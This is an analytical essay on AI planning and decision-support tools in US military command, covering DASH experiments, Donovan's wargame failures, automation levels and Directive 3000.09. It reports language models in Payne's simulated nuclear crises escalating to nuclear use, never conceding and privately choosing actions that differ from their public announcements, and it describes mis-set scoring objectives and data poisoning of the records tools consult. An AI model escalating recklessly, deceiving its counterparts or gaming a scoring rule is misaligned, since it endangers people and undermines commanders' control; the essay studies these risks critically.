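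The analysis was still under way when Ohlund spoke to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), and he gave no viability score. A score for the whole chain would be more useful than one for each tool. If each of the three steps is right 90 percent of the time and mistakes occur independently, all three are right about 73 percent of the time. The third tool may also build an excellent plan around the wrong target, and nothing in that plan would look odd.

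*DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, U.S. Air Force, 2026) describes a later DASH round, held in July 2026, in which teams had to build tools that recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action quickly. A Space Force member led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. Software measured each run as it happened, but this official account includes no speed or viability scores. Ohlund says the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to a commander's real work, but they make "97 percent viable" much harder to define.

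### Three plans on one screen

A commander who is shown three plans needs to know how likely it is that some of them won't work. If each plan has the same chance p of being viable, and the plans fail independently of one another, the chance that all three are viable is p³ and the chance that none is viable is (1 − p)³.

| Chance that each plan is viable | All three viable | None viable |
|---|---|---|
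| 97% | 91% | 0.003% |
| 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 48% | 11% | 14% |

Even if 97 percent of plans worked, about one screen in eleven would include a plan that did not, and at 70 percent the share would rise to about two in three.

Plans from one tool are unlikely to fail independently, because they use the same forecast, maps and code, and one mistake can spoil them all. For example, a single correction to one DASH-2 tool would have cut its bad recommendations from 30 percent to less than 10 percent, so more than two thirds of them had a common cause.

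In the extreme case where every failure comes from one shared fault, a tool with 70 percent viability would show three good plans 70 percent of the time and three bad ones the other 30 percent. Compared with the table's figures, this is better for a commander who wants every plan to work. It is far worse for one who needs at least one workable plan, because the chance of having none rises from 3 percent to 30 percent.

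Ranking can concentrate bad plans at the top of the list. If a record wrongly shows a firm bank at Site A, every plan that uses Site A scores too high and moves up. The brigade can guard against this error by asking for one plan per site. That would not help if the river rises at all three sites, or if the bridging company really needs five hours instead of four. A second tool might not help either if it takes its figures from the same database.

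### Calculation, geography and memory

Each DASH tool was built for one narrow job. In late May 2025, officers at the US Army War College tried a general-purpose product on much broader planning. They used Scale AI's Donovan, which answers questions and drafts plans with a language model, in a week-long secret-level war game. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes three weaknesses.

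Donovan could not calculate reliably, and its movement times were guesses. For example, a column of 60 vehicles spaced 50 metres apart is about 3 km long, so at 10 km/h it takes about 18 minutes to pass over a bridge. A language model may well produce that answer, but it may also produce 12 minutes in an equally confident sentence.

Donovan also lacked geospatial reasoning, the ability to work out how places relate to one another on the ground. This made its movement tables even less reliable, since a route depends on which roads connect and what lies between them. Like any language model, Donovan could process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and it did not retain earlier rounds of work unless someone managed this for it. A plan could therefore omit a constraint that the staff had set days earlier.

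The college used Donovan again in July. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) identifies the model inside it as OpenAI's GPT-4o. In a game about the Pacific, the tool proposed a plan that looked valid but did not account for limits on resources, and the team took half an hour to notice. In a separate exercise about a Chinese cyber-attack, Donovan's first recommendation was far more aggressive than the policy the students eventually proposed. Neither the students nor the tool mentioned Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought they should have considered.

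Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, but they conclude from the Taiwan case that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent. One exercise is weak support for such a broad claim, especially since the scenario never mentioned Taiwan and the students missed it too. The plan that ignored resources is stronger evidence of a weakness, because checking a plan against the available resources is ordinary staff work.

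GPT-4o was already more than a year old in July 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since. Calculation is probably the easiest weakness to fix, since the model can be given a calculator, and a route-finder like IFPV's should help with geography. Longer context windows help with memory, although a model can still overlook a limit in its text. A newer model may not solve the resource problem at all if nobody has given it an accurate list of the force's resources.

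Better models also have to reach the users. Wilcox and Pfaff report that the programme that paid for Donovan's licences could not pay for improvements, so Donovan's performance stayed the same. The college planned another game for spring 2026, partly to set standards for judging such systems. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* argues that newer agentic tools are mature enough for wide use within limits. Scale AI, which sells such tools, also acknowledges that there is too little comparative evidence to guide purchasing and doctrine. The 2025 failures are worth testing for in current models, but they don't establish those models' limits.

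### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Donovan's aggressive recommendation was a single case. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied escalation more systematically, with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number that the models could not see, such as 450 for the first battlefield use of nuclear weapons and 1,000 for full-scale nuclear war.

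Claude reached the 450 mark in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available. King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, highlights a figure of 95 percent for nuclear threats. In Payne's results, this is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, a category that starts with alerts and posturing.

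The effect of deadlines matters most for planning tools. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious, lost every match against the other models and reached the 450 mark only 17 percent of the time. In games with a deadline, it reached that mark every time and won 75 percent of its matches. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios also differed, so the deadline may not fully explain the change. Still, military planning nearly always has a deadline, so testing a tool only on problems without one could miss its worst behaviour.

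Critics have attacked both the way nuclear wars were counted and the study's design. Payne's simulation included random accidents, which sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one. Both of GPT-5.2's full-scale nuclear wars happened this way. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the totals include them anyway. Payne explains this in the text, but a footnote describes GPT-5.2 as having chosen nuclear war in one of those games. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of full-scale nuclear war in the tournament.

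*AI goes nuclear* (2026) reports that a senior researcher at RAND, an American research institute, questioned whether the game itself encouraged escalation. It plausibly did, because every game had a winner and 86 percent ended in a knockout, so a model that gave ground was moving towards defeat. Real governments can value a compromise in which neither side is defeated. The instructions also gave the leaders personalities, one of them "unpredictable", which may explain some of the wild behaviour.

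War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* goes further and calls it a "category error" to treat games between language models as wargaming. On this view, a war game exists to study how people think under pressure, not to search for the best move. *The Models Learned Escalation From Us* (2026) makes a similar argument, which it credits to Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie. The objection is strong against using Payne's games to predict what presidents will do, but weaker against using them to study planning software, whose job is to search for good moves. The greater difficulty is that Payne's models played heads of state, with no commander above them to rule out any option. The games are better evidence that the framing of a problem can change a model's behaviour than of how often a planning tool would recommend something reckless.

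### Wrong goals and poisoned data

A staff needs different information to find different kinds of error. The river crossing could go wrong in all of these ways:

| Kind of error | In the river plan | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing factor | The plan relies on a drone that cannot see through low cloud | The drone's limits and the forecast |
| Wrong calculation | The column needs 18 minutes on the bridge, but the plan allows 12 | Working out the time separately |
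| Forgotten limit | The plan uses a site that the commander ruled out the day before | The commander's planning guidance |
| Wrong record | The bank at Site A collapsed last winter | A recent photograph or a patrol |
| Mis-set objective | The plan leaves the bridge unguarded after 06:00 | The scoring rule and the commander's intent |
| Poisoned data | An enemy has changed the record for Site A | A source that the enemy could not reach |

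A mis-set objective is a scoring rule that rewards something other than what the commander wants. Suppose the brigade's tool awards points for each battalion that crosses the bridge by 06:00 but none for holding the bridge afterwards. It will score plans highest if they send every soldier across and leave nobody to guard it. The software has no fault in the usual sense, and every calculation may be correct. Similarly, the points COA-GPT earned for crossing bridges offset its heavy losses in the scoring. A wider search is more likely to find such plans.

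Training data can bias a tool without anyone intending it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, David Ware of the consulting firm McKinsey says that a targeting model trained on historical information will be biased towards it. If most of the river crossings in a planning tool's training examples were made in dry summers, the tool may underestimate the effect of 20 mm of rain on a river bank.

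In data poisoning, someone deliberately plants false information so that the software will give the answers they want. Strictly speaking, the term means slipping false examples into the material a model learns from, before the tool exists, but people also use it for tampering with the records that a finished tool consults, such as the entry for a river bank. Dummy tanks in a field can have much the same effect without any hacking, because the software draws the wrong conclusion from accurate sensor data.

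An accidental database error could make any of the three sites look good, but an enemy would choose the site where its artillery is waiting and alter the record just enough to rank that site first. The DASH experiments do not show how well tools resist such tampering, because the organisers supplied the data. Running more simulations would not help the brigade, because a thousand simulated crossings at Site A would all use the same false data about the riverbank.

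## What makes a tool decide rather than advise

A decision is a commitment to one option that closes off others. At the river, the commander decides on a site by committing the bridging company to it. After 02:00 the company can't start again at another site and finish in time, so the other two are no longer available. An officer who says at 22:00 that Site A looks best is giving advice, because all three sites are still available afterwards.

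An event must meet both halves of the definition to count as a decision. A river bank that collapses closes off an option, but nobody has committed to anything. Options can also close gradually. If the fuel trucks set off for Site A at 23:00, before the commander has chosen, Site B is still possible but is a worse choice than before.

People who argue about whether planning software decides or advises tend to use one of three tests: who approves the plan, which steps the software performs, or how far its output determines the result. The same tool may count as an adviser under one test and a decision-maker under another.

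### Who approves the plan

Under the authority test, the decision belongs to whoever had the power to approve the plan and did so. Software cannot hold a command, so on this test a planning tool never decides. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets US policy on AI in national security, fits this view because it defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote a post by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, that also fits: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In his next sentence, Cooper praised AI tools for doing in seconds what once took hours or days.

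The authority test is easy to apply and leaves a record. After a failed crossing, an inquiry could find out in minutes who approved the plan and when. An army needs that name, but the result doesn't depend on how much the person did. A commander who spends an hour comparing plans and one who presses "approve" after four seconds would both count as having fully decided. The test therefore can't show where the choice between the three sites was made.

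### Which steps the machine performs

The function test looks at the division of work between person and machine. Its best-known form is a scale of ten levels that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), and their version translates easily to the river:

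| Level | What the computer does | At the river |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The staff plans with paper maps |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | The screen shows all 200 plans |
| 3 | Narrows the choice to a few | The screen shows three |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen shows one plan, for Site A |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | Orders for Site A go out when the commander presses a button |
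| 6 | Gives a person limited time for a veto, then acts | Orders go out at 23:30 unless the commander objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | Orders go out and the commander gets a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person only if asked | The commander has to look up what went out |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person only when its own rules call for it | The commander may never hear of a change to the orders |
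| 10 | Decides everything and ignores people | The commander has no way to step in |

The largest jump is between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, the brigade moves only if the commander acts, but from level 6 on, it moves unless somebody stops it.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also saw that one number is too crude for a whole system, so they split the work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out) and gave each stage its own level. A planning tool could collect the forecast and unit positions with no human involvement, run all the simulations, narrow 200 plans to three, and leave the staff to write the orders by hand. Its automation would be high in the first two stages, level 3 in selecting a decision, and level 1 in carrying it out.

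Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, use a similar framework to describe decision support, the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop of the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. Decision-support software mostly helps with observing and orienting, but it also generates and ranks courses of action for the "decide" phase. They point out that similar systems have existed since the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees. Any problem with having software rank plans therefore predates language models, although those early systems could not draft 200 river-crossing plans.

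Engineers can apply the function test before anyone uses the tool, but the test has two weaknesses. First, a level describes how a tool works, not how people use it, so a commander may ignore one level 4 tool and follow another every time. Second, the stages overlap, because a tool can rule out options during analysis. If the software wrongly classes the bank at Site B as too soft for trucks, the mistake counts as analysis rather than selection, but the commander will see no plan for Site B.

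### How far the output settles the result

Under the influence test, a tool decides if its output largely settles what happens, regardless of who approves it. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways rely on this idea when they write that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". In their example, an analyst picks a target from a ranked list and asks the system for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only the weapons already nearby. The system proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and gives a new estimate of the harm to civilians. The analyst, the commander and a legal officer weigh that harm against the risk that the target will escape.

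In this example people ask all the questions and make the final judgment, but the software supplies the list, the options and the estimate. If the estimate is too low, three careful people can weigh it properly and still approve a strike they would have refused if the estimate had been accurate.

The EU Court of Justice has applied something close to the influence test in a case about loans. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. One lender refused a woman a loan after getting negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had reached her score, it explained the method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on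 it when choosing whether to sign a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

The judges were worried about a gap between the lender, which could not explain the score because it had not calculated it, and the scoring company, which said it had decided nothing. A brigade could end up in the same position, with a commander who can't explain why the screen showed no plan for Site B and a vendor that can say it only supplied a ranking.

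The ruling does not govern military planning. It interprets the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which protects individuals' personal data, and a plan for moving two battalions is not a judgment about one person's data. The regulation also excludes activities beyond the scope of EU law, and national security is a matter for each member state. American forces planning a crossing at home or abroad have no reason to consult it. A tool's influence is also harder to measure in military planning. Lenders handle thousands of applications, so a court can learn how often a low score leads to a refusal, but a brigade crosses a given river only once. Measuring how strongly its commander draws on the tool would have to be done in exercises.

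The most serious objection to the influence test is that it counts too many inputs as decisions. The engineer's four-hour figure rules out every plan that starts bridging after 02:00, and the weather forecast may rule out a site. Both largely settle the result, yet nobody would say that the engineer or the forecaster decided where to cross. A reasonable reply is that they supplied facts, which someone can check, whereas a ranking also contains a choice about what matters, such as whether speed is more important than avoiding casualties, which nobody can check by observation.

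Commanders may also approve a tool's plan because they would have chosen it anyway, so a high approval rate doesn't show that the tool influenced them. Suppose they approve its top plan 95 times in 100. If they would have picked the same plan 93 times without the tool, it may have changed as few as two choices. If they would have picked it only 40 times, the tool has changed at least 55. An exercise could distinguish these cases by giving half the teams the tool's original list and the other half the same list with the top two plans swapped. If most teams approve whichever plan is listed first, the ranking is determining the choice. If most choose the same plan in either position, that plan is probably better.

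### Who chose the weights

Many tools rank plans with the weighted sum described earlier, and this makes it possible to see exactly how a ranking contains a choice. Suppose the brigade's tool compares two plans on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Speed | Low losses | Supply | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9 | 5 | 5 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
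| Plan B | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6.8 | 7.0 |

With the first set of weights, Plan A scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.0 and Plan B scores 6.8. Moving a tenth of the total weight from speed to low losses puts Plan B ahead, even though nothing about the river, the enemy or the brigade has changed.

A change smaller than a tenth can also reverse the ranking. If the weight for supply stays at 0.2 and the weight for speed is w, Plan A scores 4w + 5 and Plan B scores 7.8 − 2w. The scores are equal when w is about 0.47. Plan A wins at 0.48 and Plan B wins at 0.46, and few people could give a reason for choosing one weight over the other.

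Whoever set the weights made part of the decision. If the commander set them that evening for this crossing, the tool only did arithmetic on the commander's own judgment. But if a vendor's engineer chose 0.5 as a default two years earlier, the engineer put speed ahead of soldiers' lives without knowing about this crossing. The weights matter only when choosing a plan means trading one criterion against another, because a plan that is better on all three ranks first whatever the weights are.

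How a tool displays its results matters as much as the formula it uses. A commander needs to see both rows of the table to notice that Plan A is faster but involves more casualties, and to choose Plan B against the ranking. The tool could also report the tipping point, for example that Plan B would come first if the weight on speed were below 0.47. That one line of text would show the commander that the ranking depends on a preference somebody had to supply.

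### The 197 plans that nobody saw

The commander chose one of the three plans on the screen and never saw the other 197. Under the authority test this is an ordinary human decision, and on the ten-level scale it is level 3. Whether the tool has decided something depends mostly on where its rules came from.

If the commander had already ruled out Site C in the planning guidance, a tool that deletes every plan for Site C is carrying out a human decision. But suppose the vendor programmed the tool to reject any bridge within 5 km of known enemy artillery, and this removes every plan for Site B, about a third of the drafts. The brigade will not cross at Site B, although nobody in the headquarters decided against it. The commander might have accepted the artillery risk in return for a firm bank and a short approach.

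Officers who draft three plans by hand also leave out hundreds of others, most of which they never thought of, so a tool that evaluated 200 plans has probably missed less. But a commander can ask an officer at 23:00 why there is no plan for Site B, hear that it's because of the artillery, and order one anyway. A commander can do the same with software only if it keeps the discarded plans, records why it dropped them and lets someone bring them back.

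The tool could show the commander a short table of the rules and the number of plans each one removed. Nobody has time to read 200 plans, but the table would take a minute to read, and the commander would easily see that the artillery distance rule had removed every plan for Site B. The tool could also show the best plan for each site, even when the three highest-scoring plans are all for Site A.

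Pruning is close to advice if a person can reopen a discarded option while there is still time to use it; otherwise, the software has ruled that option out.

### One recommendation and a running clock

A tool that shows a single plan is at level 4. Staff officers also recommend one course of action, but the commander normally sees the alternatives and a table comparing them. A commander who is shown only one plan can only approve or refuse it, and refusing it leaves the commander without a plan.

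How bad that is depends on how much time is left. At 21:00 the commander can still have the staff draft something else, so the screen is advice. At 01:50, with bridging due to start before 02:00, it is too late for that, and the same screen is very nearly a decision. It rates a 4 on the ten-level scale both times, which is a good reason not to rely on the function test alone.

At level 6, the tool treats silence as approval, even though the commander may be asleep, out of radio contact or busy with an ambush. Supporters of the authority test can argue that whoever switched the timer on delegated the decision. That works for a commander who says "if you can't reach me by 23:30, cross at Site A", because he or she knows the plan and has committed to it in advance. The argument is much weaker if the timer applies to whichever plan ranks first at 23:30, because the commander has then approved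 only a procedure for choosing a plan, and no person has approved the plan itself.

American policy on weapons already treats such defaults strictly. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can override it. The ability to override the weapon does not make its choice the operator's, and the same reasoning seems to apply to a planning tool that acts unless someone objects.

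A deadline can instead send an unanswered question to a more senior person. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of September 2026 to speed up approvals for weapons against drones. If an approving office has not answered within 30 days, the requester must notify the office of the Secretary of War. The order also calls for a signed explanation whenever someone rejects a request. A planning tool could similarly call the deputy commander at 23:30, and it would stay at level 5.

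### A tool that sends the orders

Once a commander has chosen, someone has to turn the choice into orders, and software can do much of this. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco include it among six functions that, in their account, an AI-DSS performs:

| Function | What it means | At the river |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in data of many kinds and keeps it in one connected store | Adds the new forecast and the bridging company's position |
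| Generate | Produces information suited to each user's job | Warns the logistics officer that one battalion is short of fuel, and suggests ways to resupply it |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and workflows | The operations officer makes a screen that compares the three sites |
| Automate | Carries out many of the steps that put a decision into effect | Writes the crossing orders and sends them to the units |
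| Share | Gives other authorised users all or part of the store | A neighbouring brigade sees the crossing time but not the secret details |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with other military systems | Passes fire missions to the artillery's own computers |

"Automate" is the function closest to deciding. By this definition it covers only what follows a decision, and in the example of the Maven Smart System, fire orders go to the artillery "upon human approval". A tool that waits for approval and then sends exactly what the commander approved is quickly passing on the commander's decision. It becomes the decision-maker if it sends orders without that approval, in response to a trigger such as a score above 0.7 or a change in the forecast.

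A tool can also decide, less obviously, by filling in details the commander left open. The commander approves an arrow on a map that sends two battalions through Site A. The orders must also give each company a time and a route to the bank, assign radio frequencies, and specify who waits in the open while the bridge is built. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see great value in having software write the air tasking order, which assigns every aircraft's missions for a day, including refuelling, callsigns and frequencies. Choosing a callsign needs little thought, but choosing which company waits longest under possible shellfire is a serious decision. A staff officer who makes that decision at least knows they are making one, but if software makes it, the staff may not notice.

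The other functions can close off options too. "Generate" does so by pruning them. "Interface" could do so through one proposed use, which is to pass updates automatically to logistics systems so that they replan. This does no harm if it only produces a new draft, but if it sends fuel trucks towards Site A, Site B may be out of reach before the commander has considered it. A programme owner who put all the safeguards on the "send" button would miss both the pruning and the diverted trucks.

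The US military is at least considering software that acts without waiting for a person's approval. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished revision of US targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The revision looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas a person initiates actions in today's systems. On the ten-level scale, that is a move from level 5 to level 6 or 7. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The reply and the doctrine can both be true, since the reply is about current systems and the passage in the doctrine is about future ones. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas that require unambiguous ethical guidelines,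 but it doesn't supply any.

### Thirteen steps and one approval

Generating courses of action is one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's model of battle management. A tool that performs one step and gives its output to a person is fairly easy to classify. Tools are harder to classify when they pass output to one another, as they did in the MASH experiment.

A recommendation that goes straight into another program is no longer a recommendation in the ordinary sense, even if each tool in such a chain seems only to advise. An operations officer who gets a strange estimate from the intelligence officer can ask about it, but the next program in the chain will use the estimate as if it were correct unless somebody has written a check for it.

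The final human choice can be very small. If each of the 13 steps picked one of three possibilities, there would be 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, possible sequences of choices, and a commander choosing among three finished plans would see three of them. This figure is only an illustration, because real steps are not equal and depend on one another. Still, a person who enters at step 13 chooses among variations on whatever the software settled at step 1.

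Such chains are spreading to targeting. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) notes continuing concern about the power and governance of software agents. In a statement to reporters, quoted by NDTV, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said his office is building "an interoperable network of AI agents" with human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision.

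Whether human judgment is at the centre of planning or only at the end depends on the steps at which people give approval. Approval is most useful after the steps that rule out the most options. If it were required after every step, the tools would lose most of their speed and people would soon stop reading what they approve. For the brigade, the step that most needs approval is probably the choice of site. If the commander approves Site A before the tools work out the order of march, the guard force and the fuel, the later steps fill in the details of a human decision. A commander who first sees Site A in a finished plan can't reject the site without discarding the whole plan.

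### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Directive 3000.09 is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, and it relies mainly on the function test. An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets by itself once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous one engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. It may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank those the operator has selected and time the shot. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a given model do not.

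Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must go through realistic testing, further testing after changes, and legal review. People who work with them need controls they can understand and data sources they can audit. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development starts, and senior approval again before they enter service. The main exceptions are certain defensive systems that operators supervise and some non-lethal uses against equipment. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review.

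The directive does not cover planning tools. It excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and software that proposes river crossings is not a weapon system in any ordinary sense. The directive's references to planning are mainly about using weapons, such as the provision that combatant commanders should integrate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons into their mission planning.

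The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary, which has long included a weapon's related equipment. It therefore covers target-ranking software inside a missile launcher. Whether it covers the same software on a headquarters computer that sends fire missions to the launcher is debatable and could depend on how the programme owner describes the product.

The directive requires rigorous testing of AI inside weapons and makes the Pentagon's AI office responsible for guidance on how to do it, but it does not cover AI that shapes the use of force from outside the weapon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* overstates this gap when it reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific testing protocols for it.

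### Whether planning tools belong in it

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to cover AI decision support. They reject the assumption behind its present scope, that such systems preserve human judgment because they shape the use of force but do not carry it out. Their proposed rules would make one named person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or lethal recommendations. Operators would have to review each of those targets at every stage, and the system would have to keep readable records of how it reached its output. Lawyers would also have to review the system as a means or method of warfare. Nearly all of these requirements suit a list of targets better than a plan for a river crossing, which may name no targets but can still lead to the loss of a battalion.

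*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It argues that the directive's definition depends on what a system does rather than its physical form, so software that selects targets and directs drones should count as an autonomous weapon even if it runs only on a server. This is persuasive for software that acts without an operator, but CSIS then says that the directive should cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That wording would include a fuel-planning program, because fuel lets tanks reach the enemy, and much of the other software in the headquarters. The directive's narrower definition would exclude the brigade's tool as long as it shows three plans and waits for a person to choose.

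The argument for excluding planning tools from the directive is that it aims to reduce the chance of unintended engagements, meaning force against people or things that commanders did not intend to target. When a planning tool fails, it usually causes other problems, such as a bridge that opens late or a battalion that runs out of ammunition. Wood and colleagues argue more generally that a criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another, and that rules should specify which systems they cover. A rule that covered every program that influences a commander would also cover spreadsheets and route-finders.

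The directive could cover planning tools without requiring three of the Pentagon's most senior officials to approve each one before development. It already exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this senior review but still requires them to pass tests, and it could treat planning tools that wait for human approval in the same way. Only tools that act by themselves would need the senior review. This weakens the objection that a wider scope would cause so much delay that few tools would appear.

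Other rules could also govern planning tools. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI apply to AI capabilities generally and require them to be traceable, reliable and possible to switch off. The White House memorandum ordered a policy on the governance of AI in national security systems within 90 days and standard testing methods within 120. A separate policy for planning tools could cover matters that do not belong in a weapons directive, such as who may change the weights and how long the tool must keep discarded plans. Such a policy seems better suited to a tool that only ranks plans. But a tool that can send fire orders without waiting for a person does what the directive exists to control, and calling it planning software should not exempt it.

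### A revision under way

The directive dates from 2012, and the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023 with few changes. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's head of emerging capabilities policy, called them "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" in a briefing that Breaking Defense reported. He said the Pentagon released the new version because it has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. He also stressed that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

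At a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said that the military was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive was not designed for. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, answered that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief. He cited the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran. He gave the examples of machines that hunt for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and interceptors in space that might have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch. These points all concern weapons rather than software that helps a staff make plans.

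On 5 June the White House gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The instruction leaves some room for planning tools because its wording includes adopting "AI systems that respect the chain of command", not only weapons. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the existing definitions should be updated rather than replaced, and sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap.

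Congress may settle part of the question. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from June, would write oversight of autonomous weapons into law. The same section also refers to "artificial intelligence capabilities," which could apply to planning tools that the directive does not cover. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports progress on legislation in this field, though a panel's approval is an early stage.

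The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026. It is unclear from public sources whether the Pentagon met it, or whether a new version of the directive would keep the exemption for systems that are not weapons. Under the 2023 version, the brigade's tool can discard 197 plans without being subject to the directive.

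## Whether the officer who approves a plan has decided it

At the river, the main safeguard left is that the commander has to approve one of the three plans on the screen. Several critics doubt that such approval is worth much. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a human in the loop can be "ornamental", giving an appearance of control without affecting what happens. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough, because AI shortens the time anyone has to step in.

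They argue that an approval is a decision only if the approver could have found a serious fault in the plan and refused it. Because speed, volume and trust can remove that ability, they worry that some approvals are not decisions, regardless of who signs them.

The first premise is about what the commander could have done. A commander who had the time and staff to find the fault in the plan but approved it in seconds still made the decision, though carelessly.

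Taken literally, the premise is too strict. The commander at the river can't calculate how long a bridge takes to build, yet approves plans that rely on the engineer's figure of four hours. This is harmless as long as the engineer sees the plan and would object if it allowed only three. So it is enough that somebody in the headquarters could have found the fault and told the commander in time.

A commander may also approve a plan knowing that nobody has checked it. If enemy tanks are two hours away, moving at once on an unchecked plan may be the best choice. The commander has then made a real decision to risk relying on the tool, which is different from choosing Site A on its merits.

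### Fifty hours of reading

After DASH-2, General Claude told Breaking Defense that people would have to stay in the loop "to make sure they're all viable". At 30 seconds each, one person would need 180,000 seconds, or 50 hours, to review 6,000 solutions, and Air University reports that two of the tools each produced more than that in one hour. The general rule is:

k = n × t / T

Here k is the number of reviewers needed, n the number of plans, t the time each plan takes to review and T the time available. Fifty people would have to read without a break to keep up with one of these tools for an hour.

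A single reviewer who has an hour to read the three best solutions to each of 20 problems can spend one minute on each solution. That is enough time for an officer to see that a plan uses a site the commander has ruled out, but not enough for anyone to find out that a river bank collapsed last winter.

The brigade has an easier task. One officer could skim all 200 of its drafts in 100 minutes. A proper check of a single plan takes longer, and might look like this, with invented times:

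| Check | Who does it | Minutes per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging time and state of the banks | Engineer | 15 |
| Enemy guns within range of the site | Intelligence officer | 20 |
| Fuel and ammunition after the crossing | Logistics officer | 15 |
| Order of march and time on the bridge | Operations officer | 10 |

One person would need three hours to check three plans. Four officers working in parallel would need one hour, which is how long the slowest of them, the intelligence officer, would take. If the plans appear at 22:00, the staff can finish by 23:00 and the commander can still refuse all three. But if the river rises and the tool produces three new plans at 01:30, the staff has less than half an hour, which is enough to check one plan but not to compare three.

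If a tool revised its plan every ten minutes, this staff could not finish checking any version before the next one arrived, even if the tool showed only one plan at a time, because the intelligence officer needs 20 minutes for each version. Speed and volume can therefore leave a staff unable to find a fault, as the argument claims. How often this happens depends on deadlines that the headquarters partly controls.

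### Twenty people instead of two thousand

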